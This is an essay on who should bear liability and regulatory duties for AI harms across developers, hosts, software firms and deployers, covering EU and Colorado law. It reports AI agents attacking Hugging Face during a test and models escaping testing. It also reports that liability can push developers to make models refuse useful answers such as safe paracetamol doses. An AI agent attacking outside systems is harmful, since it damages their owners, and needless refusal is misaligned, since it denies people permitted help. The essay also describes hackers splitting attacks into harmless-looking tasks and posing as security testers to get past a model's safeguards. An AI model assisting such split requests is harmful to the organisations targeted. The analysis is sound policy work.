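The argument from knowledge of use assumes that developers don't know how people use their models. That is largely true before release, and it stays true of open-weight models that customers run on their own machines, but it is much less true of hosted models. The hospital sees only its own notes, whereas the company running the model may process requests from thousands of customers. A software firm may even state, in the standing instructions it sends with each request, that its product summarises consultations in a kidney clinic.

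Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this point in their 2024 essay. They proposed that anyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They explained that catching misuse afterwards is easier than preventing it because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account. In the phishing example, an analyst cannot identify an attack from a single email about a deadline, but has reason to be suspicious when one account writes 4,000 of them to strangers at different companies. If someone reports an attack, the host can search for the account that wrote the messages. The prospect of losing the account or facing prosecution may also deter some attackers.

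At the time, they found little reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little. They named one exception, a blog post about Microsoft and OpenAI's efforts to disrupt hacking groups.

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarises conversations with its Claude models and groups similar ones together, so that staff can look for patterns without reading each chat. Clio helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. No customer could have noticed the pattern, because each sees only its own account.

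In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned affected organisations. This fits the phishing argument, since the model's training didn't stop requests that each seemed legitimate, while Anthropic, as the host, eventually recognised the pattern. But by then the hackers had broken into a few of their targets.

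A company's misuse reports describe only the misuse it found and chose to publish, so they can't show how much it missed. When an attacker uses several providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern. Other attackers download an open-weight model, and its developer can't monitor what they do with it.

Studies of ordinary use have gaps as well. In September 2025, economists working with OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT that used software to sort messages by purpose. Such a study can estimate how many people ask about their health, but not whether they followed the advice or became ill. It also covered only consumer accounts, while many of the uses that worry regulators are by business customers.

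A host may see less than expected of how even its business customers use its service. Requests from 200 hospitals may all arrive through one software firm's account. The host may also have agreed not to keep the requests, which may be why the hospitals chose that supplier. A law that required hosts to look for misuse would therefore have to specify what they could read and how long they could store it.

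The company hosting a model isn't always its developer. CERRE points out that cloud and model platforms now host many models and could be pivotal for monitoring risks, although the AI Act barely considers them. If a software firm rents an open-weight model from such a platform, the platform may have access to requests that the developer never sees.

Knowing how an AI system is deployed matters more when the system is an agent. CERRE expects agents to shift much of the risk to choices made during deployment, such as which tools a customer lets an agent use. Suppose a bank lets an agent make payments, and the agent sends $50,000 to a new supplier. The host may see the payment instruction, but only the bank can check whether it ordered anything from that supplier.

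## The case for making those who profit pay

Many people feel that whoever makes money from AI should pay for the harm it does. Suppose a bank's AI agent sends $50,000 to a supplier the bank never ordered from. Only the bank could have checked the order, but the companies that trained and hosted the model also earned fees from the agent, so under this principle they should pay too.

An English court applied the idea that those who profit should pay in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam-powered road engine burned a haystack. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan quotes the judgment in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The judge said that if the engine was profitable, its owner "ought to pay compensation", and that if it earned too little to cover the damage, it harmed the public and "ought to be suppressed".

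The judge combined an argument about fairness (whoever takes the gains should bear the losses) with one about incentives (a business that doesn't pay for its damage will cause too much of it). In debates about AI, people often add that the largest companies can best afford to pay. These arguments can lead to different rules.

### Fairness

Environmental law has a similar idea, the polluter-pays principle, which the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 1972. It originally meant that factories should pay for government-required pollution controls without subsidies. Governments later extended it to damage and clean-up. But a polluter owes the money because it pollutes, whether or not it makes a profit. The principle therefore supports charging AI companies for harm they cause, but not charging a company more because it is more profitable.

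Enterprise liability is more closely tied to gain. It treats accidents as a predictable cost of doing business, which the business should bear even if nobody was careless. Workers' compensation laws applied this reasoning to injured employees around the start of the twentieth century. In 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued for extending it to defective products. He reasoned that a manufacturer could insure against such injuries and spread the cost over all its customers.

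The principle that those who profit should pay is a strong reason to compensate a patient injured by an AI product, since she did not choose the product and others gained from it. It is much less helpful for deciding who should compensate her. Suppose that for each clinical note, the model's developer earns 2 cents, the firm that sells the note-taking software earns 50 cents, and the hospital saves $3 of a doctor's time. If each paid in proportion to its gain, the hospital would pay about 85 percent of the claim. The developer may still make far more money overall, because it sells to thousands of other customers, but those sales were unrelated to this patient's injury. People who argue that fairness requires large developers to pay are usually thinking of these total earnings, and they need to explain why the total matters more than the gain from the use that caused the injury.

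### Incentives

Suppose a company earns $5 million a year from a product that does $8 million of damage to strangers. It will keep selling the product if it owes them nothing, but if it has to compensate them, it will make the product safer or withdraw it. This argument depends on the company paying for the harm it causes, however much it profits. A 10 percent levy on AI companies' profits would raise money for victims, but a careless company would pay the same as a careful one with equal profits.

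Enterprise liability has an advantage over a rule that only punishes carelessness. It also makes a company pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable precautions, so the company has to consider whether the product is worth selling at all.

However, the incentive does little good if the company that pays can't change the outcome. Chip makers profit from nearly every AI product, but they can't stop a model from leaving an allergy out of a clinical note. If they had to pay for such errors, they would probably raise chip prices, and the notes would be no more accurate.

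### Claims larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has, so if a software firm with $2 million in assets causes $50 million of harm, most of that harm will go uncompensated. The firm also has no financial reason to care whether the harm is $50 million or $500 million, because either would bankrupt it.

Character Technologies, which made the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Families had sued it, saying that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, since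 Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company was still using up its cash. Whatever the cause, anyone with a new claim against the company now has to compete with its other creditors.

Even the largest developers could face claims they could not pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns show what each choice would cost the developer if it had to pay for any catastrophe, up to the value of its assets.

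| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected payout | Total expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The developer would choose the basic measures. Society would want the comprehensive ones, because moving from basic to comprehensive reduces the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million for an extra $190 million.

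Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law works better in this situation, because a developer that takes reasonable care can escape liability. On his figures, if a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million on them and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic measures. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive measures, escaping liability would cost $200 million, and a developer that thought only about money would still choose the basic measures and risk bankruptcy.

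Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) concluded in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that liability can't give a company enough reason to avoid harms larger than its resources. They recommended adding preventive rules, which a regulator can enforce while the company still has money. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller claims, particularly if insurers charged careful companies less, but few insurers would cover a $200 billion loss.

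Ability to pay is a good reason to worry about leaving all liability with small firms, but it doesn't mean the richest company should always pay. A large developer can afford compensation for a hospital's mistakes, but it may have no way to prevent them.

### Measuring who profits

Lawmakers who wanted to charge companies according to their gains would first have to measure those gains. If liability depended on operating profit, a developer that made a profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third would owe something for an injury in June and nothing for the same injury in July. Revenue is steadier, but much of it goes to suppliers, so some of the gain from the developer's models may end up with the companies that rent computers to it.

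A rule based on profit is even harder to apply to free open-weight models. A developer that publishes its model's parameters may earn nothing when a software firm builds a clinical product with them. It may still gain indirectly, and Ramakrishnan notes that some companies release models openly for commercial advantage. For example, a company that rents out computers benefits when more people run AI models. But a university that publishes a model for research may gain only in reputation. Such a rule would treat these two developers very differently, even though the model could injure the same patient in either case.

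### Who ends up paying

A company that the law requires to pay may pass the cost on to someone else. Suppose liability adds $1 to a developer's costs for each hour of consultations that its model summarises. If all its competitors face the same cost and hospitals badly need the product, the price will rise by nearly $1. The developer will have to absorb most of the cost if hospitals can easily go back to typing, or switch to a free model whose developer owes nothing. A public hospital that pays the higher price usually can't charge its patients more, so it has to spend less on something else.

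The incentive argument still holds if developers pass the cost on through higher prices. Those prices discourage uses that aren't worth the harm they cause, and a developer that makes its model safer can undercut its rivals. Passing the cost on does more to weaken the fairness argument, because the people who finally pay may be patients or taxpayers rather than the company's shareholders.

When a developer is liable for harm, some of the customers who end up paying for it may not use the product that caused it. Suppose a developer handles one million clinical notes and nine million recipe requests, and charges the same price for each. The notes cause $100,000 of harm, for which the developer is liable. It recovers the money by adding 1 cent to every request, so people looking for recipes pay $90,000. The developer could charge hospitals more, but only if it knows which requests come from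 them. If the hospitals were liable instead, they would bear the whole cost at first and would have more reason to check the notes.

Costs can also move up the supply chain. A hospital that expects to pay for errors will offer less for software that makes many of them, and the software firm will then offer less for the model. This works poorly when the developer sells on fixed terms or the hospital can't judge the software's quality before buying it.

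### The Product Liability Directive

European law has had to decide who pays when several companies contribute to one product. Consumers have been able to claim compensation for defective products under EU rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces those rules. The new directive makes manufacturers and some other companies liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

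Suppose a hospital in Lithuania buys a new AI note-taking assistant in 2027. The assistant leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and she nearly dies after a doctor relies on the note. The EU's Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, so she can claim against the firm that made the assistant. She has to show that the assistant was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

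She may also have a claim against the foundation model's developer, because the maker of a defective component is liable if the component made the finished product defective. The definition of a component includes intangible items and connected digital services, so it probably covers hosted models as well as downloaded ones. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the software firm's instructions. For example, if the firm had told the model to leave out anything the doctor didn't repeat aloud, the developer could argue that its model had worked properly.

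If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, which protects her if the software firm goes bankrupt. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. A small software supplier can protect itself by having the manufacturer that uses its component agree in advance not to seek repayment. In AI supply chains, the component maker is often much larger than the manufacturer, so this protection often won't help the weaker company. A contract can't take away the patient's claim, but a large developer's standard terms may limit how much the software firm can recover from the developer.

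A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer. Broadly, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Fine-tuning could qualify if it weakened a model's safeguards. The company is not liable if the defect was in a part that the modification didn't affect. That may be hard to prove for a foundation model, since further training can change its behaviour in unexpected ways.

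None of this depends on how much any company earned. The nearest thing to a benefit test is the exclusion of free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software firm had used a free model from a volunteer project, the patient could claim against the firm but not the volunteers. The hospital isn't a manufacturer, but she might sue it for negligence under national law.

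The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. The bank in the opening example would have to rely on its contracts to recover its $50,000.

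EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are likely to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found, with less than four months to go, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no progress that the law firm knew of. The Swedish parliament's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) announced on 19 November that a committee had backed a new law, proposed to take effect on 1 January 2027.

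National laws will also differ on whether manufacturers are liable for defects that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed. Manufacturers normally have a defence in such cases, but Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. A developer whose model failed in a way that no known test could detect might therefore owe compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

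### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people suing over someone's fault, including a deployer's. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

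*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook.

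The charger comparison fits a defective AI product well, but the Product Liability Directive already covers most such cases. Kokalari's reply leaves out compensation, which the AI Act doesn't provide. The case for a new law is stronger when harm occurs without a product on sale, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Van Sparrentak wanted a law that covered testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes growing debate over who is responsible for harm before commercial deployment.

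### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of liability for accidents that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Some courts have begun to treat AI models as products, which could add stricter rules, but the question is unsettled. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

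After the attack on Hugging Face, more people called for strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argued that advanced AI creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, so American courts should treat it like other ultrahazardous activities. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that several senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warned that strict liability could discourage open-source development and push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to run those businesses itself.

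Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although others receive many of the benefits. A developer may earn a fraction of a cent when a parent asks for a safe dose of paracetamol, while the answer might keep a child out of hospital. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses such information for self-harm, it has good reason to make the model refuse. Under negligence law, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

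This seriously challenges the assumption of the judge in *Powell v. Fall* that a machine should not be used if it cannot earn enough to pay for the damage it causes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of vaccine makers in the United States, some of which probably left the market because of liability. The market recovered after Congress limited their liability. But Congress also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. The example also suggests that a government can compensate victims without making each manufacturer liable for every injury.

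Some supporters of strict liability would keep it and subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about the paracetamol question, because the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered. A subsidy for each useful answer might work in principle, but no government could realistically run one.

He also considers a developer that gives a university a copy of its model, which the university carelessly fine-tunes to diagnose rare diseases. If the model then misdiagnoses a patient, he would hold the university liable and not the developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. American courts have similarly been reluctant to impose strict liability on the makers of sound components that others build into defective products. The EU's directive would probably lead to much the same result here, because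 it also requires the component itself to be defective.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law fails when nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, because a court then can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large unexplained risk can itself be careless. His legal point is sound. Courts have held, for example, that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was unpredictable, but that is weak evidence, since the first suits over foundation models are recent and several ended in settlements.

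Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law needs to change. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer from the chatbot's behaviour alone that the company was careless. He would also extend developers' duty of care to some financial and emotional harm, so that a customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent could recover her money. In the clearest cases, these changes would produce a result close to strict liability.

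Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest when a model gives useful but risky information, and when product liability doesn't apply because nothing was sold, as when someone steals a model's parameters or a model escapes during testing. It is weaker on fairness, because a patient injured by a careful developer's model would receive nothing from the developer, however much money the model made. He recognises that justice between the two parties matters, but he concentrates on preventing harm and preserving benefits, partly because the worst risks from AI are so large.

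Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough, even if it is strict. A developer that tests its model for dangers may produce evidence that a victim later uses against it, so the threat of a lawsuit can discourage testing. Strict liability would only partly solve this, because proof that a company knew of a danger could still increase the damages. Liability may also favour riskier releases, because victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if it was downloaded than if it ran on a hosted service that kept records. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to make sure developers investigate their models' dangers before anyone is hurt.

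## The case for dividing duties hazard by hazard

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer a system designed to make such images. It also may not offer one that, without significant technical changes, foreseeably produces them, unless it has reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to make such images. A clothes shop that creates adverts with a poorly protected image generator is not in breach, although the company that supplied the generator may be.

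Lawmakers here gave each party a duty that it could carry out. The supplier can filter requests and results, and the shop knows what it is asking the generator to make. People who favour dividing duties by hazard want lawmakers to reason this way about each one, instead of deciding once that developers, deployers or the richest companies should bear the main burden. A developer might then have nearly all the duties concerning weapons but few concerning hiring.

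### Teichmann's four principles

Teichmann turns this view into a framework for the AI Act, assigning duties by control, foreseeability (much the same as knowledge of use), benefit and capability. He applies them to the Act's requirement that high-risk systems be accurate, robust and secure. The developer trains a robust model and discloses its known limits, because it controls the training and has the expertise. The integrator tests the model for one application, because it can foresee the risks there. The deployer monitors performance in daily use and secures its own computers. Teichmann considers the three parties' incentives aligned, since they all gain from an accurate system.

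That last step is weak, because a developer with thousands of customers gains very little from better notes in one kidney clinic. The other three principles explain more, including why the Act relaxes some duties for developers of open models, who have given up control over later use.

When a developer and a fine-tuner disagree about who should fix a problem, Teichmann would assign it to whichever of them controls that aspect of the model and can deal with the problem. But he doesn't rank his principles, so his framework gives no clear answer when they point to different parties, as when a hospital can foresee an error that only the developer can correct.

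Most of his references to the AI Act are accurate, but several are wrong, and some of the errors make developers' duties look heavier than they are. He cites Article 53, which applies to every foundation-model provider, for duties to manage training data, reduce risks before release and document "foreseeable unintended outcomes". Article 53 contains none of these. The rules on data quality are in Article 10 and apply to high-risk systems. The duty to reduce risks is in Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk. The quoted phrase comes from an annex on the paperwork for high-risk systems. He also describes a policy that Article 53 requires as one on data law, when it concerns copyright. (A smaller slip is that the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13), not 3(24).)

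Teichmann's textual evidence is weakest for the benefit principle. He cites Recital 105, part of the Act's preamble, as recognising that a few powerful companies should not profit from foundation models without oversight, but that recital is about copyright. The Act assigns duties by role, as he notes, and none of them depends on how much a company earns.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

The Act divides its main duties among four groups. The dates for the first two come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and the dates for the other two come from the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

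| Party | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Every foundation-model provider | Document the model, inform integrators about its capabilities and limits, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers of models with systemic risk | All of the above, and test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
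| Integrators of high-risk systems | Manage risks, check data quality, document the system, design it for logging and human oversight, show that it meets the requirements | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and in some cases assess its effect on fundamental rights | As for integrators |

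Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duty and the duty to inform integrators, unless their models pose systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine foundation-model providers.

The duties for recruitment and similar uses were also due to start in August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. So the duties now in force fall much more heavily on upstream developers than those in the Act as designed. A firm that sells a recruitment tool can demand information from the model's developer today, but it has another year before it must manage the tool's risks under the Act. If the firm is already selling the tool to private employers by then, it can keep doing so without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

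A hospital in the EU may never have the deployer duties for its note-taking assistant, because the assistant would probably count as high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed an outside body's approval. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted in July 2026 that the Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A software firm that fine-tunes a model may take on a provider's duties. Teichmann calls the threshold for this a grey area, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines give a rough test. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than one third of the original training computation as a sign of such a change. For a model that took 3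 × 10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25 operations.

A firm that crosses this threshold has to document its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new one does too, so the firm must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

The test is easy to apply, but it measures the effort put into a modification better than the danger it creates. Few firms that fine-tune a model on medical letters will use close to one third of the computation used to train the original, even if their changes make it less reliable about drug doses. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that a modification creates a new model if it uses little computation but changes the model drastically. The guidelines leave open whether several small modifications count together.

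Below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines state who must keep the documentation up to date. Orrick infers that the original developer remains responsible unless the modifier releases the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the developer what it changed, so Orrick advises developers to demand reports and audit rights by contract. That can work with paying customers, but an open-source developer has less freedom to set such terms, because it may lose its exemptions if its licence restricts modification beyond reasonable safety terms. A small fine-tuned model can therefore reach a hospital without accurate documentation.

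### Colorado's two laws

Colorado tried to divide duties between developers and deployers for one hazard, discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. Deployers had a similar duty. They would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact, according to the privacy group EPIC.

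None of this took effect. The state postponed the start to 30 June 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported. The new law, which applies from 1 January 2027, removed the duties of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date.

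The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives developers and deployers different duties, mainly to inform. A developer must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data, and explain how to monitor it. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. An employer that refuses someone a job must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable.

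The law also divides responsibility after harm occurs. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the court allocates fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. A developer isn't liable under this law if the employer used the system in a way the developer neither intended nor contracted for. Neither party can use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it committed itself, which partly answers the worry about large developers' standard terms. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these rules may lead companies to keep the risk programmes that the state no longer requires. That is plausible for large employers with legal departments, but a small firm may not expect anyone to sue it.

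Foundation-model developers can largely avoid the law. The maker of a component isn't a "developer" if someone builds the component into a hiring system without the maker's actual knowledge. The law also excludes a general chatbot if its maker doesn't offer it for hiring decisions and its terms forbid that use. A company with such terms therefore has a reason not to find out whether its customers obey them. That incentive would be weaker if the law also counted what the company should have known.

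Enforcement will probably start gently. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and he usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a breach. He has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise isn't binding and asked for a delay of at least twelve months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

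### Four hazards

The table below applies Teichmann's principles to four hazards, assuming a company hosts the model. He discusses hospitals, hiring and weapons, but gives no example of fraud by a user.

| Hazard | Control | Foreseeability | Capability | Benefit | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose in the hospital's notes | Software firm designs the checks, hospital approves notes | Software firm and hospital | Developer can reduce errors, software firm and hospital can catch them | All three | Software firm, then hospital |
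| Bias in hiring | Seller of the hiring tool and employer | Seller and employer | Seller can test the tool, employer can check real results | Seller, employer and developer | Seller before the sale, employer afterwards |
| Help with a weapon | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, slightly | Developer |
| Fraud by a user | User and host | Host, from patterns in requests | Host, and the fraud's targets | Mostly the user | Host |

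The answers would all be the same without the benefit column. The evidence for a safety case also comes from different parties in each row.

Suppose a doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the AI's draft note lists the dose as fifty. The developer can supply the model's error rate for numbers and units. The software firm can show how often its product warns the doctor about an unusual dose. Only the hospital can compare signed notes with recordings to find out how many errors its doctors miss.

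One note in 10,000 will enter the record with a wrong dose if the model gets the dose wrong in one note in 1,000, warnings lead doctors to correct 80 percent of those errors, and doctors notice half of the rest without a warning. If tired doctors notice only a tenth of the rest, the figure rises to 1.8 in 10,000. No party could calculate either number from its own evidence alone. The calculation also fails if the developer tested a different version of the model from the one the hospital uses.

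A developer can test its model for hiring bias by checking whether it rates a CV differently when only the name changes. The firm selling the hiring tool can repeat the test on the finished product with typical job descriptions. But an employer can introduce bias that neither test would find, for example by requiring five years of unbroken employment, which would exclude many women who have taken time off to raise children. The employer is also the only party that can show who reached its shortlists.

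To check for this kind of bias, an employer may need data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which data protection law restricts. The AI Act originally allowed only the providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find bias. The European Union extended the permission to deployers in 2026, recognising that their actions can also cause bias, but did not make the checks compulsory. Under the permission, an employer may not pass the data to anyone else, so it can send the tool's maker a summary of its results but not the applicants' records. This protects applicants but makes it harder for the maker to trace the cause of any bias.

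**Help with a weapon.** Nearly all the evidence has to come from the developer, which can test what information about weapons the model can provide and how easily people get past its safeguards. The firm behind the note-taking assistant could show that its product rejects requests unrelated to consultations, and the hospital could show that only its staff can log in. Neither would be much evidence of how dangerous the model is elsewhere. The Act requires the developer's tests only for models with systemic risk. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, the CERRE paper on the Act's chain of duties, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) share Carey's doubts about using training computation to identify such models. A smaller model trained on specialised biology data might need the tests more than a larger general one.

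In one kind of user fraud, someone asks a chatbot to produce payslips, changes the name and sends them to a bank with a loan application. The developer can show that its model refuses openly fraudulent requests, but the model can't refuse every request for a payslip because honest payroll clerks need them too. The host can show how it looks for suspicious accounts and how quickly it closes them. The bank can show that it confirms salaries with employers, although that check is part of the bank's own fraud controls, not the chatbot's safety case.

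### Errors that fall between duties

Dividing duties makes it easier for each party to blame another. After the wrong dose, the developer can blame the microphone, the software firm can blame the model, and the hospital can point out that it followed the instructions. All three may be right, since the model may have met its advertised error rate, the warnings may have worked as designed, and the doctor may have read the note as carefully as the hospital required. Duties that are each reasonable can still fail to cover the combination of circumstances that harmed the patient, although Teichmann believes that his allocation stops anyone from evading responsibility.

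An injured patient may still get compensation, because the EU's new product liability rules let her claim the full amount from any liable company. But to prevent the next error, a regulator needs to know which party should have noticed that the precautions were inadequate even when combined.

One remedy is to make a single party assemble the whole safety case before the product goes on sale. The integrator is usually the best choice, since it deals with both the developer and the deployer. Meyers and colleagues also see value in making one party, such as the system's provider, primarily responsible before a product reaches the market. The integrator would have to notice when evidence was missing, though it would not have to produce all of it. This could be a heavy burden for a firm with a dozen employees, so the requirement makes sense mainly for products that can cause someone serious injury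 or the loss of a job.

The Act comes close to this for high-risk products, but leaves gaps after the sale. Once the high-risk rules apply, a hospital will have to report a serious incident to the product's provider and the authorities. Developers of models with systemic risk must also monitor and report incidents. Other model developers have no comparable duty, and Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require them and the firms downstream to share incident reports with each other. If the assistant runs on a smaller model, the assistant's maker could learn that the model confuses fifteen with fifty and never tell the model's developer, even though twenty other medical products might have the same fault.

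Supervision is divided in a similar way. The Commission's AI Office oversees foundation models, as well as products made by the same corporate group as their model. National authorities oversee most other products and nearly all deployers. In the wrong-dose case, the AI Office might have the model's documents while a national authority has the hospital's logs. They can cooperate, but only once somebody suspects that the model is at fault.

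### Information that suppliers withhold

A divided safety case depends on each supplier telling the next party what it knows. The Act's most useful provision for this is the developer's duty to inform integrators, which no contract can waive. The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs, but a small firm may have little influence over the terms. This requirement also covers open foundation models, though it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with every firm that downloads its model.

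The European Union amended its rules in 2026 to strengthen another duty. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes the provider, but the original supplier has to help. The amendments specify that this help includes handing over technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

However, the supplier owes no such help if it clearly stated that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A supplier shouldn't have to support a use it has ruled out, but it could forbid medical uses, discover that 50 hospitals are paying to use its system that way anyway, and still keep the documents to itself. It would be fairer to the hospitals to end the exemption once a supplier knows about the use and continues to accept payment. But this would give suppliers a reason not to look for forbidden uses, so the rule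 would also have to cover uses that are obvious from their own records.

Developers may also withhold information to protect trade secrets. A document from the New Mexico Legislature criticised Colorado's 2024 law for letting companies hide evidence of discrimination by calling it a trade secret. The replacement law still protects trade secrets, but a developer that withholds information a deployer needs must tell the deployer that it is doing so. The AI Act also protects trade secrets and would benefit from a similar rule. A software firm that knew the developer was withholding its test results for regional accents could run its own tests or choose another model.

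Disclosure duties also can't produce information that nobody has. Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act doesn't require a developer to search for dangers, so one that tests little can comply while having little to report. Careful developers have longer lists of known faults, which may put customers off. Requiring a few standard tests for every commercial model would make the lists easier to compare, at some cost to small developers.

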